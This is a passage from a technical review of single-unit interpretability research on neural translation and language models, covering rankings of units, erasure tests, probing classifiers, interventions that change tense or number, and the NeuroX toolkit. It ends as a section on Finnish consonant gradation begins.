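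Training 18 networks also takes a lot of computation. Bau and colleagues tried a variant that takes less, comparing the final version of one network with versions saved earlier in the same training run. Of the top 50 units, 34 in the English-Spanish network and 33 in the English-Arabic network were the same as in the comparison between separate networks.

### Erasing the top and bottom of the list

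To test whether highly ranked units matter, Bau and colleagues ran the encoder as usual, set the chosen units to zero at every input word, and then ran the decoder. In an English-Spanish network, erasing the top 50 units lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while erasing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 2 to 3. The result was similar for the MaxCorr, MinCorr and regression rankings. Erasing just the top five SVCCA directions lowered BLEU by 15 points. MaxCorr also separated important from unimportant units in the English-French and English-Chinese networks.

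The difference is large, and the ranking that predicted it used no information about translation quality. But part of the difference may come from the size of the units' activations. Setting a unit to zero changes much more if its activation is usually near 0.8 or −0.8 than if it is always close to zero. If units with strong activations also tend to correlate better across networks, they would rank at the top and do more damage when erased, whatever they encode. Replacing each unit's activation with its average would have reduced this problem. Erasing 50 random units would have shown whether the top units are unusually important or the bottom ones unusually unimportant.

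Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, ran a similar test on five small Transformers. Using the baseline of Gurnee and colleagues, they classed about 5% of the neurons as universal. Setting these to zero changed the next-word predictions substantially, while setting the other 95% or so to zero changed them very little. The second result is surprising and needs to be replicated. The universal neurons in the first layer had a much larger effect than those in later layers.

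### Position, word identity and the gender of Spanish nouns

To see what the top units respond to, Bau and colleagues then calculated how much of the variance in each unit's activation is explained by the word's position in the sentence, and how much by the word itself. The table shows eight of the 20 units that MaxCorr ranked highest in one English-Spanish network.

| Unit | Explained by position | Explained by word | What it responds to |
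|---|---|---|---|
| 464 | 92% | 10% | Position in the sentence |
| 260 | 0.7% | 94% | "and", "or", "well", "addition" |
| 49 | 11% | 6% | Several words after "and" or "or" |
| 221 | 1% | 30% | Beginnings and insides of noun phrases |
| 120 | 0.1% | 84% | Plural nouns |
| 269 | 0.1% | 80% | Gender of the Spanish noun |
| 232 | 0.6% | 31% | Text in parentheses, quotation marks or brackets |
| 210 | 0.6% | 45% | Dates |

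The percentages for words are slightly too high because a word that occurs only once in the test text has no variation left to explain, so it counts as fully explained for any unit. Several units have values of only about 6%, so the distortion cannot be much larger than that. Unit 260 clearly depends on the word. "Well" and "addition" are probably on its list because "as well as" and "in addition to" also join things together. Unit 49 depends on how recently a conjunction occurred, not on the word or its position.

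Bau and colleagues labelled 13 of the top 20 units in the MinCorr ranking as position units, against four in the MaxCorr ranking. This makes sense, since a word's position in the English sentence is the same whatever the output language. But having so many position units makes the missing baseline more of a problem. If much of the layer varies with position, random mixtures of its units will too, and they would also correlate with unit 464. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018), a companion paper from the same group, found the same position units with a classifier-based method. Others had already reported units that count words in translation networks without attention.

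The regression and SVCCA rankings favour word identity instead. Bau and colleagues take this to mean that information about the current word is often spread over several units, because a word has many properties, whereas a few units are enough to represent position.

Unit 269 is the most informative entry in the table. It is strongly positive at "islands", "activities" and "measures", and strongly negative at "states", "principles" and "aspects". The usual Spanish translations of the first group are feminine (*islas*, *actividades*, *medidas*) and those of the second are masculine (*estados*, *principios*, *aspectos*). Nothing in English distinguishes the two groups, so the encoder can only have learned the difference from the error signal that reached it from the Spanish output during training. The pattern is therefore very unlikely to be an accidental by-product of reading English, though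 it does not prove that the decoder uses unit 269 to choose between *los* and *las*.

Other units respond to combinations that people would be unlikely to label in advance. One is strongly negative at a number that opens a sentence, as in "31 . Recognizes the important contribution", but not at later numbers or other opening words. Numbered paragraphs are common in UN resolutions, so the unit probably marks list items. A unit in an English-Arabic network seems to detect four digits rather than years, since it responded to "7439th" and "10.15" as well as "2015". Three of MaxCorr's top 20 units remained wholly or largely unexplained.

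Sajjad and colleagues classify this kind of search as needing no labelled data but requiring a person to interpret the results. They also note that it does not by itself connect a unit with the model's predictions. Erasure and the control experiments described below are separate tests.

### How well single units predict grammatical labels

For some features, Bau and colleagues measured how well one unit's activation predicts the labels assigned by an automatic tagger. Their probe fits a bell curve to the activations for each label, using their mean and variance, and gives each word the label whose curve is highest at that word's activation. With two labels, this usually amounts to a threshold on the activation.

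The best unit for detecting words inside parentheses, quotation marks or brackets had an F1 score that ranged from 0.35 to 0.81 across the 15 translation networks. In many networks, one unit stood out. In one English-Russian network, for example, the best unit scored 0.81 and the second-best only 0.15. But the two best units scored 0.35 and 0.33 in one English-French network, and 0.45 and 0.41 in one English-Arabic network, so the information in these networks seems to be spread across units. Another English-Arabic network, trained on a different part of the same corpus, had a unit that scored 0.75, so even networks with the same design and language pair don't always develop a dedicated parenthesis unit.

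MaxCorr ranks units without using the labels, but its ranking agrees with them. It placed the parenthesis unit in its top 30 in 12 of the 15 networks. In the other three, which had the lowest scores, the unit ranked 38th, 85th and 228th.

For noun phrases, the probe classified each word as beginning a phrase, inside one or outside. Using the best unit in each network, it classified 64% to 78% of the words correctly. Unit 221, the best in the English-Spanish network, is positive at the first word of a phrase and negative at the rest, such as "Regional" in "the Regional Service Centre". Beginnings are easier to recognize than the phrase endings in Lopyrev's catalogue because they depend less on the words that follow.

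Bau and colleagues give no baseline for these accuracies. In the test sentence "7439th meeting , held on 11 May 2015 .", four of the nine words and punctuation marks are outside noun phrases, so always answering "outside" would be right 44% of the time. Giving each word its most frequent label would do better, since "the" almost always begins a noun phrase and "of" is almost always outside one. Some of unit 221's accuracy may come from such regularities, since the identity of the word explains 30% of the unit's variance. An accuracy of 78% is probably well above chance, but it is hard to judge how good 64% is.

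The best tense unit in an English-Arabic network had an F1 score of 0.66. Its activation is positive at present-tense verbs such as "recognizes" and "recalls", and negative at past-tense verbs such as "published" and "disbursed". It is also negative at "held", so the unit does not simply detect the suffix "-ed". But it is weakly positive at the nouns "videos" and "punishments", and positive at "Spreads" used as a noun, all of which end in "-s" like "recalls".

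These scores come from the published version of the paper. The November 2018 preprint gave somewhat different scores, with 0.56 for the tense unit and 0.37 to 0.76 for parentheses. It also listed two different units as the best at finding where noun phrases begin, with F1 scores of 0.66 and 0.59. In the published version, unit 221 ranks first with 0.63 and the other unit second with 0.56.

### The tense unit's counterparts

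Bau and colleagues found the closest match to the English-Arabic tense unit in each of the other 17 networks. In the 14 other translation networks, the absolute correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.69. Seven of the 14 matches were the best tense predictors in their networks, and 13 were among the ten best. Two of the three English-Chinese matches were among the weakest, perhaps because Chinese verbs do not mark tense.

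In the three networks that only copied English, the correlations were −0.03, −0.19 and −0.33. The figures do not fully support Bau and colleagues' conclusion that tense emerges in networks that translate but not in those that copy. In the third copying network, the matching unit was the best predictor of tense, with an F1 score of 0.51. Several matching units in translation networks scored lower, including one English-Russian unit at 0.08.

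A copying network also has to distinguish "supports" from "supported" to reproduce them, so its encoder must pass on the difference in some form. The weak correlations suggest that it has less need for a unit that represents tense separately from the identity of the verb. A translation network has a reason to group verbs by tense, because its decoder must give them all the corresponding endings in another language. This explanation is only plausible, because there were just three copying networks and one of them had a fairly good tense unit.

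### Changing one activation to change the translation

The final experiment tests whether changing a unit changes the feature in the output. One motive was to correct gender bias. The Turkish pronoun *o* can mean "he" or "she", but in September 2018 Google Translate translated *o bir doktor* as "he is a doctor" and *o bir hemşire* as "she is a nurse". If a system's operator knew the person's gender from another source, setting the right unit might correct the translation.

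Bau and colleagues used an English-Spanish network and proceeded as follows:

1. They labelled the English sentences and their Spanish translations with an automatic tagger, for example for past and present tense.
2. An alignment program, trained on 2 million sentence pairs, linked each English word to its Spanish counterpart.
3. For every encoder unit, they measured how well its activation at the English word predicted the label of the Spanish word.
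4. At each word whose label they wanted to change, they set the best unit, or the best few, to a new value α and ran the decoder.
5. They tagged and aligned the new translation, and counted a success if the English word now had a counterpart with the desired label.

In step 3 they predicted the Spanish label because they wanted to control the Spanish output. The new value depends on two averages:

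```
α = μ1 + β × (μ1 − μ2)

μ1 = the unit's mean activation for the original label
μ2 = its mean activation for the desired label
β  = a number that sets the strength of the change
```

Suppose a tense unit averages −0.4 for the past and 0.3 for the present, and the aim is to turn past into present. With β = 0, the new value is the average for the past. With β = −1, it is −0.4 − (−0.4 − 0.3) = 0.3, exactly the average for the present. With β = −2 it is 1.0, which overshoots the target, and with a positive β the unit moves away from it. (If the paper has μ1 and μ2 the wrong way round, as its form suggests, β = 0 would give the target's average and positive values would overshoot.)

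Tense was the easiest to control. The table shows what happened when they changed the single most predictive unit, using the most successful value of α:

| | Past to present | Present to past |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs changed | 1,225 | 3,235 |
| Desired tense | 820 (67%) | 1,586 (49%) |
| Original tense | 85 (7%) | 256 (8%) |
| Both tenses | 9 (1%) | 30 (1%) |
| Neither tense | 311 (25%) | 1,363 (42%) |

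At this setting, BLEU fell by about 2 points. Even a perfect change of tense would lower the score, because the reference translations keep the original tense.

The best success rate was 37% for number (singular or plural) and 21% for gender, both with five units. Changing more units did not help.

The number experiment includes a series of translations that shows how narrow the useful range can be. Bau and colleagues changed one unit at the word "parties" in "The interested parties":

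| α | Spanish output | Number |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | *abiertas particulares* | plural |
| −0.5 | *Observaciones interesadas* | plural |
| −0.25 to 0 | *Las partes interesadas* | plural |
| 0.125 | *La parte interesada* | singular |
| 0.25 | *Cuestion interesada* | singular |
| 0.5 and 1 | *Gran útil* | singular |

At values between 0 and 0.125, the change works as intended. The article and adjective become singular along with the noun, although the intervention affected only "parties". Bau and colleagues attribute this agreement to the decoder's knowledge of Spanish. At 0.25 the noun becomes "question", at 0.5 the output is "great useful", and at −0.5 the noun becomes "observations". The unit therefore affects the choice of word as well as its number. An LSTM's hidden state can reach all these values, but most of them may be far from normal for this unit and this word.

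### What the 67% shows

Changing one number out of 500, at one word, usually put the Spanish verb in the other tense. This is much stronger evidence that the decoder uses the unit than a correlation or a probe score, because a unit can vary with tense even if the decoder ignores it, but changing such a unit would not affect the translation. Very few verbs kept their original tense in either direction, so changing the unit disrupts the old tense more reliably than it produces the new one.

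The size of the effect is less certain, because the counts cover only the changed translations. Translators often render a verb as a noun or an infinitive, so some of the 311 verbs with neither tense may have had none to begin with. Some of the 820 successes may already have been in the present. Bau and colleagues count tense loss as a partial success, but without the same counts for the unchanged translations, we can't tell how much of that loss the intervention caused. They also chose the unit and the value of α using the same sentences on which they counted successes. This should inflate the success rate only slightly, because there were more than a thousand verbs and only a few settings to choose from.

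The definition of success also doesn't cover the rest of the sentence. "Gran útil" has the correct grammatical number, and would count as a success if the alignment program linked either word to "parties". Setting an unrelated unit to an equally unusual value would have helped show how specific the effect is.

Several of the printed examples use values that no LSTM could produce, since hidden states lie between −1 and 1. For "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities", Bau and colleagues obtained the present tense with α = −20 in French, 10 in Arabic and −50 in Chinese, where the output became "is supporting". If the decoder gives the changed word half its attention, a value of −20 puts that entry of the context vector at about −10, ten times its natural limit. Impressively, the French verb changed from *a appuyé* to *appuie* and the rest of the sentence stayed the same. But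 these examples, which Bau and colleagues call cherry-picked, show how the decoder responds to values it would never normally receive. The Spanish and Russian examples are better evidence, because α values of 0 and −1 were enough to produce the present tense.

Setting a unit to a value it normally takes can still put the network in a state that never occurs naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* for most shapes that a network's natural states could form. Suppose the natural states of two units are all the points within a distance of 1 from zero. Then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but copying the first unit's value from the first state into the second gives (1, 1), which is at a distance of 1.41. In the tense experiment, one unit is set to a value typical of the present tense while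 the other 499 keep the values they had for a past-tense verb, a combination that may never occur in ordinary text.

Grant and colleagues built networks in which such a state activates an otherwise dormant pathway and still produces the output the researcher expected. In other cases the deviation is harmless because later layers ignore it. How the decoder produces the present tense matters for the claim that the network ordinarily uses this unit to determine tense, but not for the claim that the unit can control tense.

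The second claim would also need the opposite test, erasing only the tense unit and counting how many verbs come out in the wrong tense. Few would if other units carry the same information. Bau and colleagues erased units in large groups and measured BLEU, so their results do not show how many tense errors come from erasing this unit alone.

Newer work on tense has moved from single units to directions in a model's internal state. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) added a fixed vector for the desired tense to the internal state of two Transformers, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, at every step of generation. They counted a sentence as a success only if it had the desired tense and was not degenerate, for example by lacking a verb or repeating itself. When the models could write any sentence, the success rates were 94% and 96%.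 When they had to repeat or transform a given sentence, which is closer to translation, the best rate was 73%.

Even when steering succeeded, it could change what a sentence was about. When one model was steered towards the past, it produced a sentence about sunshine at a wedding instead of one about background checks for employees. Klerings and colleagues found such shifts only because they compared the steered and unsteered sentences. In translation, a BLEU score partly guards against this, but an average over a whole test set can hide serious damage to individual sentences.

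### Why gender was harder

Bau and colleagues suspect that number and gender are more distributed than tense. Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (*Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, 2025) go further and cite the experiment as evidence that gender information is widely distributed across the network. They knew of no other attempt to control gender through a translation model's internal states.

Spanish grammar may also explain the low success rate for gender. Most verbs have a past and a present form, but most nouns have a fixed gender. *Isla* (island) is always feminine, so the decoder can only change the gender by choosing a different noun. It does this in both printed examples, where "parties" changes from *partes* to *partidos*, which usually means political parties, and "questions" changes from *cuestiones* to *temas*. Many nouns have no suitable synonym of the other gender, so the success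 rate would be low even if a single unit carried all the information about gender. Nouns for people, such as *doctor* and *doctora*, would be a fairer test and are the ones that matter for bias. The 21% is for gendered words in general, in UN documents that are mostly about states, measures and resolutions.

This explanation does not work for number, since nearly all the nouns involved have both singular and plural forms. The decoder may instead have received conflicting information. In "these parties are", for example, "these" and "are" also mark the plural, and the intervention did not change their activations.

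In MIT News' *Putting neural networks under the microscope*, Belinkov suggested that researchers might reduce bias by tracing the units responsible for gender, but called the control experiments "still a work in progress". Gender bias persists in Transformer translation models. Manna and colleagues gave three English-Italian Transformers pairs of sentences that differed only in "he" or "she". The models chose the correct gender for the profession in both sentences for only 6%, 30% and 38% of the pairs.

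More recent attempts at gender control use sets of neurons. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) identifies a separate set in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 for each of three kinds of wording, then switches off two sets to favour the third kind. The share of the desired wording stayed the same or rose slightly, while the shares of the other two fell or barely changed. The sets were less reliable when identified from less text.

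## Translation units found with a classifier for grammatical labels

Bau and colleagues ranked the units of their translation networks, then tried to work out what the top ones respond to. In the companion paper, *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi and colleagues also used a method that starts with grammatical labels such as "noun". They trained a classifier to predict the labels from the encoder's activations and, for each label, selected the units with the largest weights. They call this method linguistic correlation analysis.

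The method can search for any labelled feature, but it will miss features that nobody thought to label, such as the numbers that open paragraphs in UN resolutions. Its rankings also mean less when the classifier outperforms simpler ways of predicting the same labels by only a small margin, as it did for English parts of speech.

### From activations to a ranking

Dalvi and colleagues trained LSTM encoder-decoders with attention and a two-layer bidirectional encoder to translate between English and French, using UN documents, and from German to English, using data from a 2014 evaluation campaign for spoken-language translation. They equate 50 units with 2.5% of the total, which implies about 2,000 units, or 500 for each reading direction in each layer. They also trained LSTM language models, which predict the next word, on the input side of the same data.

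The analysis has four steps:

1. Run about 20,000 sentences through the trained encoder and record every unit's activation at every word.
2. Label each word with an automatic tagger, for example with its part of speech.
3. Train a logistic regression classifier to predict the label from the activations.
4. Rank the units by the size of their weights in the classifier.

The classifier has one weight θ for each combination of label and unit. With z for the activations, it minimizes this loss:

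```
score(label, word) = sum over units k of  θ_label,k × z_word,k

P(label | word)    = softmax of the scores over all labels

loss = − sum over words of log P(correct label | word)
       + λ1 × sum of |θ|
       + λ2 × sum of θ²
```

Without the last two terms, this would be an ordinary classifier, which usually gives some weight to every unit. The λ1 term penalizes weight at the same rate however small it is, which pushes the less useful weights to zero. The λ2 term penalizes large weights much more than small ones, which favours spreading weight across several units.

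Suppose two units have identical activations and the classifier needs a combined weight of 2 on them. Putting all of it on one unit adds 2 to the sum of |θ| and 4 to the sum of θ². Giving each unit a weight of 1 adds 2 to both sums. The λ1 penalty is therefore the same either way. With that term alone, if one unit predicted the label slightly better, it could receive all the weight, and its near-copy would look irrelevant. The λ2 term prevents this because it penalizes the uneven split more. The combination, called an elastic net, is a compromise between finding single specialized units and finding groups of units that respond alike.

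Dalvi and colleagues set both penalties, λ1 and λ2, to 0.00001 after trying a range of values on English parts of speech. Accuracy was 94.0% without penalties and 93.4% with the chosen values. It fell to 14.3% with the strongest penalties, presumably because all the weights were close to zero and every word received the same tag.

For a single label, they sort the units by absolute weight and count down the list until they reach a set share of the label's total weight. Here is an example with invented weights:

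| Unit | Weight for "month" | Weight for "noun" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| E | 0.1 | 1.1 |

The absolute weights in each column add up to 4.0. If the share is set at 75%, unit A is enough for "month", but "noun" needs E, C and B. To rank units across all labels, Dalvi and colleagues start with a very small share and raise it gradually, adding units to the list as they qualify for any label. In the example, A and E come first, followed by C, B and D. A unit that matters only for one rare label can therefore rank near the top.

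The size of a weight also depends on how widely the unit's activation varies. A unit that stays between −0.05 and 0.05 needs ten times the weight of one that ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 to have the same effect on the score, and the penalties discourage large weights. Dalvi and colleagues do not mention rescaling the activations, so an informative unit with a narrow range could be ranked incorrectly.

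### The named units

Dalvi and colleagues print examples or lists of top words for six units.

| Unit | Their label | Where it is most active |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Negation | "no", "No", "not", "nothing", "nor", "neither", "or", "none", "whether", "appeal" |
| 1925 | Month | "August", "July", "January", "September", "October", "presidential", "April", "May", "February", "December" |
| 1590 | Number | 50, 10, 51, 61, 47, 37, 48, 33, 43, 49 |
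| 1902 | English verb | Positive at "Supports", negative at "misappropriated" |
| 590 | German article | German articles such as *eine* |
| 1903 | Position | Negative at the start of a sentence, near zero in the middle, positive at the end |

Unit 1960 is better evidence of a negation unit than anything in Lopyrev's catalogue, where the only candidate responded to function words in general. Seven of unit 1960's top ten words are negative, and they belong to several parts of speech, so the unit does not simply follow one grammatical tag. Of the other three, "or" and "whether" introduce alternatives, as do "neither" and "nor", so the unit may respond to both negation and alternatives. "Appeal" fits neither description. Comparing the unit's activation at "or" in negative and positive sentences would help show whether it responds to the sentence's meaning or only to particular words.

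The label for unit 1925 fits well. Nine of the twelve months are on the list, and a list for a unit that detects dates in general would probably have included some days or years. Only "presidential" does not fit. If it was rare in the text, a few unusual activations could have put it on the list, but checking this would require word counts, which the list does not give.

"Number" may be too broad a label for unit 1590, because its top ten words are all two-digit numbers written in digits. The English-Arabic unit that Bau and colleagues described similarly responded most to four-digit numbers. Their encoder built its word vectors from letters and digits, while the encoder containing unit 1590 used a learned vector for each word, so it could group two-digit numbers only if they occur in similar places, for example as paragraph numbers.

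Dalvi and colleagues describe unit 1902 as having positive activations on third-person present verbs and negative activations on past-tense verbs. But in their example, about recovering "funds misappropriated under the Qadhafi regime", "misappropriated" is a participle, not a past-tense verb. The unit might therefore distinguish forms in "-s" from forms in "-ed", whatever their tense. Bau and colleagues' experiments, which changed the tense of translated verbs, are stronger evidence that translation models have tense units.

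Dalvi and colleagues measured how well sets of hundreds of units predict the labels, but not how well each of the six units does so alone. For example, they did not measure how often unit 1960 stays inactive at a negation.

### Labels with few units and labels with many

Dalvi and colleagues measured how widely each kind of information was spread across the translation models' units by counting the units that make up a quarter of each label's total weight. Months needed only a couple of units. The full stop at the end of a sentence, wh-adverbs such as "when" and "where", and German postpositions each needed fewer than ten. Nouns, verbs and adjectives needed several dozen, and locations were also spread across many units.

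The pattern largely follows the linguistic distinction between closed and open classes. A closed class has a small, fixed set of members, such as the twelve months, while an open class, such as nouns or place names, keeps gaining new ones. Months also occur in very similar contexts in UN documents, mostly in dates, so an encoder can easily treat them alike. Nouns are far more varied, so one unit is unlikely to separate all of them from all other words.

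The counts do not show that two units are enough to recognize a month, because three quarters of the weight for months lies on other units and Dalvi and colleagues did not test the top two alone. The counts also depend on the penalties, since a larger λ1 would concentrate the weight on fewer units and a larger λ2 would spread it over more. Comparing labels is more reliable than relying on any single count, because the same penalties apply to every label.

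The result for locations is compatible with Lopyrev's headline-generation model, in which unit 1 responded to the names of people and countries, because a unit can respond to most names even if many other units also carry information about them. Lopyrev catalogued only the 20 units that determine the attention weights. These units can direct attention to a name just by distinguishing it from the surrounding words, while the content units, which he did not catalogue, have to specify which name it is. A translation encoder has to do both. Lopyrev's label is also narrower, since there are only about 200 countries and agency reports mention the same ones repeatedly.

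Both patterns can occur in the same network. Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad (2022) applied linguistic correlation analysis to Transformers in *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models* and again found that locations involve many units. They also found that a single unit in XLNet, one of these models, was strongly negative at "Paris", "Qatar" and "Doha".

Dalvi and colleagues also compared the top units for related labels in the LSTMs. All adjective forms shared some units, while comparatives and superlatives also had units of their own. Several units for the third-person singular and plural of the future tense matched a single unit for the future tense as a whole. Dalvi and colleagues conclude that the model recognizes a hierarchy of linguistic properties. But the labels already contain this hierarchy. Every third-person future verb is also a future verb, so a unit that helps predict the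 narrow label will often help predict the broad one.

### Keeping only a tenth of the units

To test the ranking, Dalvi and colleagues kept only the top or bottom units and set all the others to zero. In the masking test, they used the classifier already trained on all the units. In the retraining test, they trained a new classifier on the selected units alone. The table gives the accuracy for English parts of speech in the translator, where the classifier with all units scored 93.5%.

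| Units kept | Masking, top | Masking, bottom | Retraining, top | Retraining, bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69.8% | 15.8% | 89.1% | 80.6% |
| 15% | 78.3% | 17.9% | 90.5% | 84.8% |
| 20% | 84.1% | 21.5% | 91.2% | 87.2% |

The gap in the masking test is very large, but the method almost guarantees a gap. The bottom units have the smallest weights, so a classifier that keeps those weights can hardly use them. The 15.8% is little better than the 14.3% that Dalvi and colleagues obtained with the strongest penalties. The test confirms that the classifier relies on the units it weights most heavily, but it does not measure how much information the others contain.

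A classifier retrained on only the roughly 200 lowest-ranked units tagged four out of five words correctly. Retraining also shrank the gap between the top and bottom units from 54 points to 8.5. The top units still do better, so the ranking has some value, but the lowest-ranked units also contain much of the information that helps predict parts of speech.

After retraining, the top tenth of units in the language models scored 25.5 points higher than the bottom tenth, averaged over four sets of labels, compared with 12.8 points in the translators. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that translators distribute information more widely, but add that the difference in architecture could also be responsible, since the language models read in only one direction. If the layers were the same size in both, the language models had half as many units, and a tenth would be about 100 units instead of 200. German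 also raised the language models' average considerably, with a gap of 45.5 points.

### Comparison with a list of words and tags

One can predict parts of speech quite well without a neural network. Dalvi and colleagues' baseline gives each word the tag it had most often in the training data, and gives unknown words the most frequent tag overall. On English, this baseline tagged 91.6% of words correctly, compared with 93.5% for the classifier with all 2,000 units.

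The next table compares the baseline with the translators' results for all six sets of labels. Morphological tags combine features such as person, number and tense, and semantic tags mark meanings such as "location" or "event". The last two columns show results for retrained classifiers.

| Labels | Baseline | All units | Top 10% | Bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English parts of speech | 91.6% | 93.5% | 89.1% | 80.6% |
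| English semantic tags | 84.2% | 90.1% | 85.6% | 73.4% |
| French parts of speech | 92.8% | 93.2% | 88.4% | 72.1% |
| French morphology | 89.5% | 88.0% | 73.5% | 65.8% |
| German parts of speech | 89.3% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 77.1% |
| German morphology | 83.7% | 87.3% | 79.3% | 75.4% |

For English parts of speech, even the top 20% of the units, with 91.2% accuracy, did not quite reach the baseline. But the classifier sees only the activations, not the word itself, so units from which it can recover 89.1% of the tags must contain a lot of relevant information. However, that information could simply be the identity of the word. If some units indicated only that the current word is "the", a classifier could learn that "the" is a determiner without the network having any general representation of determiners.

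Ambiguous words would be a better test. "Appeal" can be a noun or a verb, but a list of words and tags always gives it the same tag. To distinguish the two uses, the top-ranked units would have to draw on context. Dalvi and colleagues do not report results for such words separately. The full set of units exceeds the baseline by 1.9 points, which suggests that the encoder has some information from context, but not that the top-ranked units hold it.

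The evidence is stronger for German parts of speech and English semantic tags, where the top tenth of the units beat the baseline by 2.1 and 1.4 points and the bottom tenth scored well below it.

French morphology is the weakest case. Dalvi and colleagues write that the classifiers beat the baseline everywhere except on French parts of speech in the language model, where the classifier scored 92.4% and the baseline 92.8%. But their figures contain another exception, since the translator's classifier for French morphology scored 88.0% against a baseline of 89.5%. They used the baseline to check that the weights were meaningful enough to rank units by, and the translator's ranking for French morphology fails that check. This may also affect the supposed hierarchy of future-tense units. French is the only one of the three languages with a separate verb form for the future, so that comparison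 must use the French morphological tags. The classifier for the French language model slightly beat the baseline, at 90.1%, but Dalvi and colleagues do not say which network the future-tense units came from.

### Erasing the grammatical units

Belinkov and colleagues acknowledge that classifier results are only correlational evidence. For more direct evidence of what the translation model uses, Dalvi and colleagues set the English-French encoder's units to zero one group after another and measured BLEU. They followed the rankings for parts of speech and semantic tags, and the cross-model ranking, which orders units by how well they correlate with units in separately trained networks.

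Erasing units in the order of either the part-of-speech or the semantic ranking lowered BLEU less than erasing the top units of the cross-model ranking, but more than erasing its bottom units. Erasing the semantic units lowered BLEU slightly more than erasing the part-of-speech units. According to Sajjad and colleagues, erasing the top cross-model units had a larger effect because they mostly respond to position, conjunctions and punctuation, which are more critical to the translation than the linguistic concepts.

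The translation model may also store the same grammatical information in other units. This is plausible because a classifier retrained on only the bottom tenth of the units could still predict most tags. But retraining lets the classifier learn new weights for those units, while the decoder's weights are fixed, so copies of the information help the decoder only if it already uses them. BLEU alone can't show whether such copies made up for the erased units.

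Strong or variable activations alone do not explain why erasing the top units in the cross-model ranking does so much damage. In the German-English translator, Dalvi and colleagues also ranked the units by the variance of their activations and by their distance from the mean. These lists shared less than 10% of their top 50 units with the cross-model list, and erasing units in either order did less damage.

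### The same method on Transformers

Durrani and colleagues later repeated the analysis on BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, three Transformer language models, each with 9,984 units across all layers. Closed classes again needed few units (as few as 10 for determiners or numbers), while nouns and verbs needed many more.

The ranking mattered even less after retraining than it had in the LSTMs. For English parts of speech in BERT, all the units gave 96.2%, the top 5% gave 95.9%, a random 5% gave 94.1%, and the bottom 5% gave 93.2%. Durrani and colleagues conclude that many different subsets of units carry the same information.

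In the masking test, keeping the top 20% of BERT's units gave 90.2% accuracy, compared with 28.5% for a random 20% and 16.9% for the bottom 20%. The gap between the top and bottom units is partly a result of how the penalties λ1 and λ2 were chosen. Each pair of values was scored by the difference in accuracy between the top and bottom 20%, minus the accuracy lost to the penalties. Because this score favors penalties that make the gap large, the gap's size is not independent evidence that the ranking is right.

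They also added a check that the LSTM study lacked. They gave every distinct word a random label, which a classifier can learn only by memorizing words. With all of BERT's units, the classifier still got about 82% of these labels right, and with the top 5% it got about 64%. Selecting units therefore reduced memorization considerably, though 64% is still high for meaningless labels.

Further training can change how widely grammatical information is spread across a model's units. Durrani and colleagues trained XLNet and BERT further to judge whether a sentence answers a question, then repeated the part-of-speech test. Accuracy with the bottom 5% of XLNet's units fell from 91.2% to 10.4%, while the top 5% still gave 94.7%. Accuracy with BERT's bottom 5% stayed at about 93%.

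The ranking method also matters. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) compares linguistic correlation analysis with a ranking computed directly from the activations, without a classifier. When Durrani and colleagues tried this alternative on BERT, its top units did almost as well on parts of speech, at 95.5%, but scored only 90.4% on phrase boundaries, compared with 95.0% for the classifier-based ranking.

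### The NeuroX toolkit

The group published its methods as software, described in *NeuroX* (Dalvi, Nortonsmith and colleagues, 2018). The program has a visual interface and ranks units by the cross-model method, by linguistic correlation analysis or by simple statistics such as variance. A user can select a unit, view its top words and its activations across a text, set it to zero or another value, and see how the translation and the overall score change. This makes it easy to follow up a label such as "negation" with an intervention.

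That first version worked with only one machine translation library. *NeuroX Library for Neuron Analysis of Deep NLP Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and Durrani, 2023) presents a redesigned toolkit for Transformers with six ranking methods and the random-label check. The toolkit can also label text by simple rules, such as marking every word that ends in "-ing". Some of the top words the paper lists for a unit don't fit the unit's label, much like "presidential" and "appeal". A RoBERTa unit for verbs in "-ing" has "bonuses" among its top five words, and a BERT unit with the same label has "creates".

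*ConceptTracer* (2026) introduces a tool that starts from single units and labels chosen in advance, which most newer tools do not, and describes this kind of analysis as underexplored. The tool's developers knew of only one other interactive application, Neuronpedia, which focuses on features that researchers extract by training an additional network on a model's activations.

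## Units that mark a sound change in Finnish word inflection

A unit that predicts parts of speech may only encode the word's identity. In *Do RNN States Encode Abstract Phonological Alternations?*, Silfverberg, Tyers and colleagues (2021) chose a feature that is harder to confuse with the identity of a word or letter. They trained networks to put Finnish nouns into the genitive, which often changes a consonant inside the word, and looked for units that respond to the change whichever consonant it affects.

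### Consonant gradation

The Finnish genitive singular ends in *-n*. For *auto* ("car") nothing else happens, and the genitive is *auton*. In many other nouns the last *p*, *t* or *k* changes as well:

| Change | Dictionary form | Genitive | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| kk → k | *kiukku* | *kiukun* | anger |
| pp → p | *kauppa* | *kaupan* | shop |
| t → d | *maito* | *maidon* | milk |
| p → v | *leipä* | *leivän* | bread |
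| k disappears, i → j | *aika* | *ajan* | time |
| k → v | *puku* | *puvun* | suit |
| nt → nn | *lento* | *lennon* | flight |
| k → kk | *liike* | *liikkeen* | movement |

Linguists call this consonant gradation. In every row but the last, the consonant weakens, usually because the *-n* closes the final syllable. In *liike*, the pattern is reversed, and the genitive has the stronger consonant. Words of this kind once ended in a consonant, which closed the syllable and weakened the *k* in the dictionary form. They have since lost that final consonant but kept the weakened *k*.

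Silfverberg and colleagues distinguish 17 such changes. The genitive triggers all of them, although the letters involved have little in common. A network could memorize each change separately, with one unit for *kk* → *k* and another for *t* → *d*, or it could develop a general signal that the consonant changes at this point, with other units determining the letters. The network receives letters as arbitrary symbols, so the input does not mark *p*, *t* and *k* as related. A unit that responds to gradation in all three would therefore be evidence of a general signal.

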